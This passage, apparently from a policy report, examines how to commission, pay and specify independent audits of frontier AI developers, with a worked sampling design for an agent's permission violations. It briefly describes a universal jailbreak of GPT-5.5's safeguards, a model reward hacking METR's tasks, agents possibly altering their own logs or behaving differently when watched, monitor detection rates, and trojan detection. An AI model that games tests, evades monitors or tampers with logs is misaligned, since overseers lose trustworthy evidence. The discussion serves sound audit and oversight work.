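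Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from reduced pollution at $7,300. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the state had adopted part of the package. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the new scheme of January 2015 included random allocation, predetermined fees and rechecks. The experiment lasted two years, so it is uncertain how well this works over the long run, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

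The package would be harder to use for AI audits, because a second team can't repeat an auditor's judgement about a company's safety culture as easily as it can remeasure a factory's waste water. A commissioner could have a second team rerun a random fifth of the technical tests on the same checkpoint. To check the rest of the audit, it might plant faults and see whether the auditor reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical contract, in which the client secretly changes something to test whether the agent reports it.

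### Credit ratings

Credit ratings involve a similar conflict of interest. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang examined how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations (investments made from bundles of debt). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

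This fits the formula, since an auditor with more future work to lose has a stronger reason to please the client. But unlike the Gujarat study, neither of these studies assigned the payment system at random, so other differences between the teams or agencies may explain part of the result.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee when it dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still use another agency next time. AI audit contracts should also require advance payment because it costs almost nothing to arrange, although a developer could still decline to renew the contract if it disliked the auditor's findings.

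### Six ways to appoint and pay an auditor

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. AI already has a few alternatives. Brundage and colleagues say that today's assessors are funded by both donations and company payments. They also list other possible sources of money but don't recommend any yet, because there is so little evidence about how well they work.

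| Arrangement | Bias it removes | Bias it adds | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer appoints and pays | None | Auditors compete to please developers | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Auditor raises its own money | Fear of losing the fee | Wish to please donors | METR |
| Government tests, or hires a tester | Developer's choice of auditor | Political and national interests | UK AI Security Institute |
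| Levy pays for a pool of assigned auditors | Shopping for leniency | Influence over whoever assigns them | None yet; California's expert group has raised assignment |
| Insurer appoints and pays | Wish to please the developer | Indifference to losses the insurer won't bear | Proposal only |
| Government licenses private regulators | Freedom to choose an unapproved auditor | Licensed regulators compete for developers | SB 813 in California, in part |

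Letting the developer appoint and pay the auditor has advantages. It needs no public money, and the developer can hardly refuse access to an auditor it chose. A developer that wants outsiders to believe the result can give up some of its power over the auditor, for example by hiring the auditor for a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short.

Auditors who raise their own money, such as METR, can criticise a developer without losing a fee. But donors may prefer an auditor who shares their view of how dangerous AI is. These auditors also choose which developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors set priorities partly by what they expect to learn, so a risky developer might go unaudited if they expect to learn nothing new from it.

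*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. They are heavily involved at every stage of aviation audits, but they leave audits of radio device security to private auditors and only check those auditors.

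Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle governance and security under public oversight. Their study describes how governments have divided the work but did not measure the quality of the audits. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff. Brundage and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Besides the cost, another concern is that a government may be lenient with a developer that it sees as a national champion or relies on as a supplier.

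A levy with assigned auditors would be closest to the Gujarat reforms. The levy could be small. Even for the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law, with revenue just over $500 million, 0.2 per cent of revenue would raise the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. Deciding who assigns the auditors is harder. If an industry association does it, developers may collectively regain the influence each has given up. The auditors would also be sure of work, so somebody would have to check that they were doing it properly.

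Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. (Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may have an interest in that view.) But if an insurer's policy pays out at most $100 million and an accident does $2 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $1.9 billion. It may also be content to charge a higher premium for a dangerous system, while the public would prefer a safer one.

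In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for licensed private regulators. Under their proposal, the government would choose the outcomes and license private bodies to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these bodies but could choose which. They expected competition between the bodies to produce cheaper and better methods of oversight.

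Companies could choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government's ability to spot leniency and withdraw the regulator's licence. Leniency would be difficult to spot when disasters are rare. If a disaster happens once in 20 years, even an ineffective regulator may have a perfect record for most of that time. California's SB 813 resembles the proposal, except that developers do not have to hire an approved auditor.

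### Safeguards in the EU's Digital Services Act

When companies choose and pay their own auditors, lawmakers usually set rules meant to protect the auditors' independence. For example, Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year at their own expense.

Under the law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and an auditor may not work for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor must not have provided related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to provide any in the 12 months after it.

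The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) interprets these services broadly, including advice on governance, staff training, software development and even a one-off test of compliance for the platform's internal use. However, the rules do not exclude the firm that audits the platform's accounts, and that firm may have a large fee to protect. The platform also picks the auditor and is responsible for verifying its independence, but it must attach the contract to the published report so outsiders can see its terms.

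Platforms published the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* These auditors did find breaches, and Compact (2026), a KPMG magazine, reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions.

The auditors were much more lenient on the duties that matter most. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require platforms to assess and reduce their "systemic risks", which include threats to public health and civic debate. Only X received a negative conclusion on these articles. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing its risks.

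Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, used EY's audit of Facebook as a main example. EY copied its audit criteria from the text of the DSA and, where it could, added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, and Meta's threshold began at seven infringements in a year. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY challenged one of Meta's definitions. AI auditors could do much the same under Illinois law, since they will check developers against frameworks the developers wrote.

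EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in the Facebook audit because the Commission was already investigating them and might have evidence EY hadn't seen. EY said Meta had cooperated fully. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design and operation of the platform's algorithms, a disclaimer that would leave little to assess in an audit of an AI system.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, instead gave conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. For example, X had claimed to have made a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but it couldn't produce one. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the investigation was still open and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

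Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. That seems plausible to me given the sequence of events, but X may have had other reasons. AliExpress also changed auditors, and it hadn't received a negative conclusion on systemic risk. Other auditors can draw a lesson from X's decision whatever its motive was. They had also seen that giving no conclusion is safer, because an auditor who gives none can't later turn out to have been wrong.

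KPMG (2026) reports that in the second round the share of negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent and the share of fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, calls this a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed some problems, but KPMG's three categories add up to 100 per cent in both years, so it appears to have left out the withheld conclusions. If so, the figures would improve whenever a new auditor withheld a conclusion where its predecessor had reached a negative one, even if the platform had changed nothing.

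### Safeguards in a market with few developers and few auditors

A public register of conflicts of interest is the easiest safeguard to introduce for AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. A useful register would also list any free use of models, valued at the normal price, shares held by audit staff, and any job negotiations with the developer.

A register may show that few or no suitable auditors are left. If five auditors have the skills for a job, but two sell software to the developer, another has a chief scientist with shares in the developer, and a fourth did the previous audit, random assignment has only one auditor to choose from. The commissioner might do better to accept a conflict it can manage, for example by keeping the chief scientist off the audit, than to insist on an auditor with no ties.

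Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These could make it harder to staff audits, because they estimate that dedicated assessment bodies employ only a few hundred full-time specialists. One compromise is to bar people only from auditing their former employer. If five of an auditor's 35 staff came from one developer, they could work on audits of every other company. They would have to sell their shares in their former employer before doing so, since an engineer with a stake in one developer could profit from bad news about another.

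A cap on the share of an auditor's income that may come from any one client is hard to meet when there are few developers to audit. Suppose the cap is 15 per cent (an illustrative figure). An auditor whose only income was equal fees from all six developers in the White House agreement would get 16.7 per cent from each, and so would break the rule. An auditor with three clients paying $1 million each would need about $3.7 million from other sources to comply.

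Large accounting firms could easily meet such a cap, because AI audits would be a tiny part of their business. A strict cap could therefore push audits towards the kind of firm that dominated the first European round. It also wouldn't address an auditor's dependence on access, which doesn't appear in the auditor's accounts.

More importantly, a cap protects the auditor from one powerful client but not from a market where every client wants leniency. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms shared about 340 audits in the first year, roughly eight each, so the typical firm did not depend on a single plant. Even so, false reports were common under the old system. Duflo and colleagues explain that a reputation for leniency also helped an auditor win work from other plants.

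Rotation has a similar weakness. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change their financial auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform of company audits did not include it. In principle, rotation helps because an auditor in its final year has no renewal to lose, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when Duflo and colleagues found the false reports. The ten-year limit in the Digital Services Act can't force out the first auditors until the 2030s.

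With six developers and three capable auditors, three-year rotation would bring each auditor back to the same developer after six years away, and the auditor would always be looking for its next job among the same six companies. Rotation also takes time away from auditing, because each new team has to learn how the developer works. If that takes six months, it uses half of a one-year term but only a sixth of a three-year term. Duflo and colleagues also suggest terms longer than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about each client.

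Rotation makes more sense if someone other than the developer chooses the next auditor. Then the auditor gains nothing from a reputation for leniency, and the developer can't replace the auditor for writing a critical report. In a market this small, an auditor could serve a fixed term of about three years while its lead staff changed more often, and a rival could repeat part of its work.

The rival's checks would raise the chance of exposure, but someone also has to impose the penalty. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. An auditor that lost accreditation would lose future work from every developer, which even a small auditor that couldn't pay a fine would want to avoid.

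Until such a body exists, a commissioner can get some of the same protection by contract. It can let an outside panel choose the auditor, pay the auditor in advance, fix the term and set aside money for a second team. A developer that commissions its own audit can do all of this voluntarily. If the developer refuses to give up the right to replace the auditor, an insurer or customer who reads the report should ask why.

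## Writing the specification

A commissioner needs a specification, the part of the contract that describes what the auditor must do or deliver. Without one, the commissioner may buy the wrong work even if the auditor is independent and paid in advance.

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a developer's coding agent stays within the permissions its users give it. The insurer could specify an input by buying 40 days of an expert's time, or a method by naming five tests for the expert to run. It could also use an output-based specification, which would ask for the rate at which the agent exceeds its permissions, measured to a stated accuracy, and leave the method to the expert.

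An expert can waste the 40 days a specification requires, or run its five required tests faithfully without examining the real problem. Specifying an output instead avoids both failures, but only if the insurer can tell whether it got what it asked for. It often can't when the report finds no problems, so an audit specification usually needs some minimum inputs and methods as well.

### How performance-based contracts work

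Wherever practicable, American federal agencies must buy most services under contracts that describe the required outcome, without saying how the supplier should achieve it or how much effort that should take. Agencies should also prefer a fixed price. These rules are in the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules that GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, adopted after an executive order of April 2025.

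The older text, *Subpart 37.6*, is more detailed. A contract needs measurable standards, for example of quality or timeliness, and a method for assessing the supplier against them. Any incentive payments must correspond to those standards. The agency can write the surveillance plan for checking the work or ask bidders to draft it. A still earlier version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR 37.6 Service Contracts*, tied total payment to how well the services met the standards and called for procedures to cut the fee when the services fell short.

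An office cleaning contract might require clean floors on 98 per cent of mornings, with inspections on random days and a deduction from the cleaner's fee if too many floors are dirty. The commissioner of an audit can't inspect the verdict this directly, but it can inspect the auditor's records, have another team repeat some of the tests, and plant faults to see whether the auditor finds them.

As with the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, the fee can depend on these checks as long as it doesn't depend on the verdict. For example, an auditor with incomplete records might lose 10 per cent of its fee, whether it praised or criticised the developer.

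Some commissioners know what decision they face but not how to test a model. The federal rules allow an agency in that position to publish only its objectives and constraints, and let each bidder propose the detailed work and the standards. Bidders may propose standards they can easily meet, so the agency has to judge whether the proposed standards meet its needs. It then has to write the ones it accepts into the contract, along with the methods for assessing them. An insurer without technical staff would have to hire someone to do this, preferably someone other than a bidder.

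An AI regulator that outsources its audits still needs people who can understand them. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, contracts for recommendations or analyses that can influence government decisions need special oversight, and the agency must assign enough qualified employees to provide it.

### Why vague outputs and fixed lists of tests both fail

A contract for "a report on whether the model is safe" names an output but does not set its length or the amount of testing behind it. An auditor could fulfil it with five pages written after a day of testing. The phrase also leaves open who might be harmed, under what conditions, and how often harm can occur before the model counts as unsafe. Whatever was discovered later, the commissioner could not clearly show that the auditor had failed to deliver, and so would have no grounds for withholding payment.

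Some of this vagueness is hard to remove. The outline of *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, warns that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria and that certain characteristics of systems based on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty. A commissioner that cares about something of this kind should ask for the auditor's reasoned opinion and label it as an opinion, because a score would suggest more precision than anyone has.

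NIST also distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits a particular use. An auditor can verify a model for its developer without knowing anything about hospitals, but has to know what a hospital will use the model for to validate it for that hospital. A request for a report on "safety" doesn't make clear whether the auditor is to verify the model or validate it.

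A list of named tests is much more precise, but it becomes outdated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of models' hacking ability run by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor whose contract specified 10 million tokens would have met its terms but underestimated the model's ability.

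Test results also depend on the harness, OpenAI's term for the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a model carry out a task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information as the session gets longer. A contract that listed last year's harness might leave compaction out. Tests named in a contract can also become too easy or leak into a model's training data. NIST decided not to prescribe particular methods in its planned standard because the field is changing too quickly.

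Fixed methods are still the right choice for comparing models, such as when an insurer wants to know which of two agents is more capable. METR, for example, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. It uses the same tasks and scoring for every model, and it retested models when it changed its tasks and software. If the insurer instead wants to know what one agent can do at its best, it should set a standard of effort and let the auditor choose the methods.

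### What a usable specification contains

The specification starts with the claim to be tested, because the rest depends on what kind of claim it is. OpenAI describes three kinds of claims that an evaluation can test. Although OpenAI is itself an audited company, it mostly recommends harder tests.

| Kind of claim | Illustrative example | Test conditions | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|---|---|
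| Capability | The model cannot complete a certain cyberattack | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | Why the effort was strong enough |
| Comparison | Model A completes more coding tasks than model B | Same tasks, scoring and budget; shared or standardised harnesses | The shared conditions and their limits |
| Safeguards | The filters withstand an expert attacker | The strongest credible attack for that kind of attacker | Safeguards tested, attack used and effort spent |

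The specification should next define the threat, including the attacker's skill and resources. A filter that stops a novice may not stop a professional. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that carried the pattern from one step to the next. If a contract specifies only simple prompts, the auditor can't make claims about attackers this skilled. Giving testers an unrealistically large budget, however, can exaggerate the danger.

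In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers should publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Developers assume that they have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think such assumptions may be defensible for misuse by humans, because testers can compare themselves with human attackers. They see no way at present to defend them for an AI system that acts on its own and might find a route no human would think of. A specification should therefore require the auditor to state these assumptions and say how well each one is supported.

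A model's name doesn't identify the system well enough. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to record the version, the provider, the test code, all relevant settings and whether safeguards were on. For an agent, the commissioner should add the tools it could use and the permissions it had.

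A minimum for elicitation effort keeps the auditor from stopping too early. It might require the auditor to keep raising the budget until another doubling barely changes the result, or else to report the result as a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works on 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

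Elicitation can also go wrong when the auditor tailors prompts to the test questions. As a rough guide, the International Network recommends using two to five questions for exploration, then 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning and the remainder for the final result. The sets must not overlap. According to the Network, using the same questions for tuning and for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The split makes the final sample smaller, so an auditor who starts with 200 questions might have only 50 left for the reported result.

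The specification should also state what evidence would refute the claim. The parties should agree on this before testing begins, because a bad result is much harder to explain away once they have settled in writing what it would mean. The Network describes a strict version called preregistration, in which the evaluators review and approve the planned experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model.

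The parties also need to agree on what counts as success on a task. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Either figure could have fulfilled a contract that asked only for METR's headline number.

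Finally, the specification should set tolerated error rates and require the auditor to state what it did not test. That statement needs a date, because NIST considers evaluation results time-bound. It should also name the changes, such as a new model version, that would make the report obsolete.

If the claim is about how a company works, the auditor will need different evidence. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer interview questions for everyone involved with a system, from its leaders to the people it affects, and a table of good practice for judging each stage of the system's development. They tried these on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. The early results are encouraging, but neither test resembles an audit of a frontier developer.

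### A worked specification

Suppose the insurer settles on the claim that the developer's coding agent acts outside its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal sessions. This is a claim about propensity, or how often a system does something rather than whether it can. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate such claims, and the Network excludes them from its guidance, so the insurer has to work out more of the specification itself. All the terms below are illustrative.

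| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between January and March, the agent acted outside its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal sessions |
| Authorised scope | The files, accounts, networks and actions that the session's written permissions allow; any other action counts, even a harmless one |
| Threat | The agent exceeds its permissions without anybody asking it to; misuse by staff is excluded |
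| System | One named version of the model, harness, tools and monitoring; a change to any of them starts a new sample |
| Main evidence | Complete logs of 30,000 sessions, which the auditor picks at random from all sessions |
| Minimum elicitation | A further 500 sessions designed to tempt the agent out of scope, reported separately |
| Verdict | No violations: claim supported. One to six: unresolved. Seven or more: claim refuted |
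| Tolerated error | At most a 5 per cent chance of supporting the claim if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher |
| Not tested | Sessions without logs, later versions, customers' use, and whatever else the auditor left out |

The 500 designed sessions give the agent a reason to misbehave, which ordinary work may rarely do. The auditor must keep these sessions out of the main sample because they don't show how often the agent misbehaves in normal use.

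The figure of 30,000 comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true chance of a violation in any one session. The chance that a session has no violation is 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding none in *n* independent sessions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The insurer wants this to be at most 5 per cent when *p* is as high as the claim's limit. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

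When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. An auditor who finds no violations in *n* sessions can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, *n* has to be about 30,000 (29,956 without the approximation). An auditor who found no failures in 50 test questions could say only that the failure rate was below about 6 per cent.

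"95 per cent confidence" means that an agent exactly at the limit would get through the audit without a recorded violation only about one time in 20. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per session, 30,000 sessions take 2,500 hours, or about 62 working weeks for one person. At $200 an hour, the review alone would cost $500,000. An insurer that budgeted for 40 expert days would get about 320 hours, enough to review 3,840 sessions. Even if the reviewers found no violations, that sample would support only the claim that violations occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,300 sessions.

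The test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent that exceeds its scope on average once in 20,000 sessions satisfies the claim, but has a 78 per cent chance of at least one violation in the sample. For an agent that does so once in 100,000 sessions, the chance is still 26 per cent. The table includes an unresolved verdict because one violation in 30,000 sessions isn't enough to show that the claim is false, and the insurer shouldn't treat the developer as though it were.

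An auditor that finds one violation could review more sessions. A sample of about 47,400 sessions with one violation would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence if the auditor had planned that sample size from the start. But if the auditor stops at 30,000 when it finds no violations and continues to 47,400 when it finds one, an agent whose violation rate is at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6 per cent, above the agreed 5. The parties need to agree in advance on a rule for extending the sample, and make the sample large enough to keep that chance at 5 per cent.

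### What the bound assumes

The calculation relies on several assumptions that a developer or auditor could easily break, sometimes without meaning to.

The auditor must sample from all the sessions. If the developer supplies the logs, it may leave out crashed sessions or experimental projects, which is where violations seem most likely. The auditor should independently check the number of sessions, for instance by comparing the logs with billing records for computing time. An agent that exceeds its permissions might also alter its own logs, so the logs need to be stored where the agent can't reach them.

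The sessions must be independent, but many of them will involve the same project, and one badly configured project could produce a hundred violations while the others produce none. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With ten sessions per project and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 30,000 sessions would then be worth fewer than 16,000 independent ones, and the auditor would need about 57,000. The correction is larger when agents work together, because a single plan could involve hundreds of sessions.

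The bound holds only if reviewers notice every violation. If they catch only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), because each session's chance of producing a recorded violation falls from *p* to *pd*. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of violations, the auditor needs 37,500 sessions and, at five minutes each, 3,125 hours of review. Estimating *d* requires separate work, and five minutes may not be enough to review a session in which the agent worked for hours.

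An AI monitor could read every session and pass the suspicious ones to people. If it flags 2 per cent of sessions, and the monitor and the reviewers each catch 90 per cent of the violations they see, the combined detection rate is 81 per cent. The auditor would need about 37,000 sessions, but people would read only about 740 of them, which takes 62 hours. Most auditors will probably want to use a monitor because it leaves people so much less to read. The bound then depends on the monitor's 90 per cent detection rate. The Network advises evaluators to check automated scanners against human labels on a representative sample, but violations are so rare that such a sample may contain none.

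The bound also applies only to the system and period sampled. It is a doubtful guide to later behaviour if the agent recognised that it was being watched or if its work has since changed. An agent that would exceed its scope only when it saw an unusually valuable opportunity could complete 30,000 ordinary sessions without a violation. Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar worry about AI systems that act on their own, and sampling more ordinary work would do little to address it.

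The calculation also doesn't show that 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable rate. At a developer with 100,000 sessions a day, an agent could meet the claim and still exceed its permissions almost ten times daily. The claim also counts opening the wrong file and attacking another company as one violation each. An insurer worried only about such attacks should write a separate claim about serious violations, with a much lower limit. Sampling alone probably can't support that claim, because a limit of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million sessions to test.

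### The European tender

In 2025, the European AI Office looked for contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divided the work into six contracts, or lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total budget at €9.08 million, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gave the deadline for bids as 25 August.

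A procurement adviser's forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the budgets. The largest, €2 million, was for the risk of cyberattacks. The risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and from loss of control had €1.8 million each. Harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination had €1.2 million each, and the remaining €1.08 million was for software to test agents.

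For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model how harm might happen and set thresholds. They build new tests that only the Commission can see, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and a report template. They also brief the office regularly and carry out more complex work on request, such as red-team exercises and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous.

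This specification is mostly a list of products and activities. The notice's description sets no standard for how well a new test must predict real danger or how many faults it should catch, so a contractor could deliver everything on the list and still leave the office with poor tests. But the office could hardly have set such standards before anyone had modelled the risks. It seems to be paying for help writing better specifications later. Keeping the new tests private is also sensible, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

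The adviser complained that tenders like this usually go to the same consultancies, which can handle the paperwork but don't know the subject. He thought a bidder needed at least one significant past project, and that an organisation with fewer than 15 people should find a partner. This time specialists won some of the work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, would lead the CBRN lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, plus three subcontractors. The sociotechnical work went to Technopolis Group, which had already helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice.

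FAR.AI's contract lasts three years. If the consortium received the whole €1.8 million, its six organisations would share €600,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the budget leaves little room for deep work on many models.

Smaller contracts can be vaguer still. The British government's notice for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, worth about £64,000, describes the work by repeating the title. The contract itself may contain more, but the notice doesn't show what the reviewer had to establish.

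### Detectors scored on hidden answers

The American intelligence research agency IARPA defined the output of its TrojAI programme much more precisely. It wanted software that could inspect a model and detect a trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into the model. For example, an image classifier with a trojan might read road signs correctly unless they carry a particular sticker.

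The organisers trained many models, put trojans in some of them and kept a set hidden from the research teams. Teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden models. For each model, a detector had to output the probability that the model contained a trojan. Teams could use any method, because the organisers knew which models contained trojans and could score the results.

One of the measures was cross-entropy, which penalises misplaced confidence. If a detector assigns a 50 per cent probability of a trojan to a model that has one, the penalty is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it assigns 1 per cent, the penalty is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. A team therefore scores better by admitting uncertainty than by declaring a model clean without good reason, whereas auditors who sell clean reports rarely face such a penalty.

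A commissioner could use the same approach to choose between auditors or monitoring tools. But the organisers have to make the faults themselves, so a detector may score well because it recognises how they made their trojans, and then miss one made by somebody else. The approach is also much easier to apply to a file that either contains a trojan or doesn't than to a company's management.

### New York City's hiring audits

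Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The law requires the auditor to divide the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

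This is cheap, clear and easy for another auditor to repeat. It is also very narrow, since the required audit doesn't cover age, disability or how well the tool picks workers. The law sets no passing score either, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The bigger problem has been compliance. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give job applicants. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether an employer without a published audit had no such tool, had decided that its tool didn't count, or was ignoring the law.

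In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI audits rarely hold anybody accountable, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. New York's experience is consistent with this, and also shows the importance of specifying who has to be audited. Illinois's thresholds for computing power and revenue leave frontier developers less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. A private commissioner has a similar problem when the developer decides which of its systems count as "the agent".

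### Paying for each fault

Under a bounty scheme, the commissioner pays anyone who reports a confirmed fault. Software companies have long bought reports of security holes this way. Bounties suit reproducible faults, such as a universal jailbreak, because the commissioner can check them before paying. The commissioner doesn't pay for unsuccessful searches, and people with unusual skills can take part without winning a contract.

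An unclaimed bounty is at least as hard to interpret as a clean audit report. The reward may have been too small, the access too limited, or the bounty hunters busy elsewhere, and the commissioner usually doesn't know how many hours participants spent or what they tried.

The incentive also shrinks as the system improves. Suppose the insurer gives hunters the 30,000 logs and offers $50,000 for each session in which the coding agent exceeded its scope. If the agent does so in one of every 10,000 sessions, hunters can expect to find three violations in 2,500 hours of reading, which comes to $60 an hour. At one in a million, they can expect 60 cents an hour. Sensible hunters would then stop reading, but the insurer needs someone to read all 30,000 logs before it can rely on the absence of violations.

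Bounties also seem to conflict with the rule, which the EU applies to audits of online platforms, that an auditor's pay must not depend on what it finds. An auditor paid per fault would have a reason to exaggerate, or to report one fault as five. Audits are usually biased towards the developer, and bounties would bias them against it, but a reader who needs a balanced conclusion can't rely on either kind.

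An audit can combine a flat fee with bounties for finding faults if different people receive them. The auditor receives the flat fee, treats the bounty hunters' reports as evidence, and is the only one to draw a conclusion about the system as a whole. Someone other than the developer should decide which faults qualify for a bounty, since the developer would save money and embarrassment by rejecting them. The auditor's staff should not be allowed to claim bounties, or they could leave a fault out of the report and collect the bounty for it later.

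## Agreeing access, publication and escalation

The insurer's auditor can't review 30,000 session logs unless the developer hands them over, and the review is useless to the insurer if the developer can stop the auditor from sharing its findings. The commissioner needs to settle both points before anyone signs, because a developer has little reason to make concessions afterwards.

### What each grade of access can establish

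Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access lets an auditor read and alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and use its gradients, which show what small changes inside the model would make a given output more likely.

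Some claims also require evidence from outside the model.

| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it can still miss |
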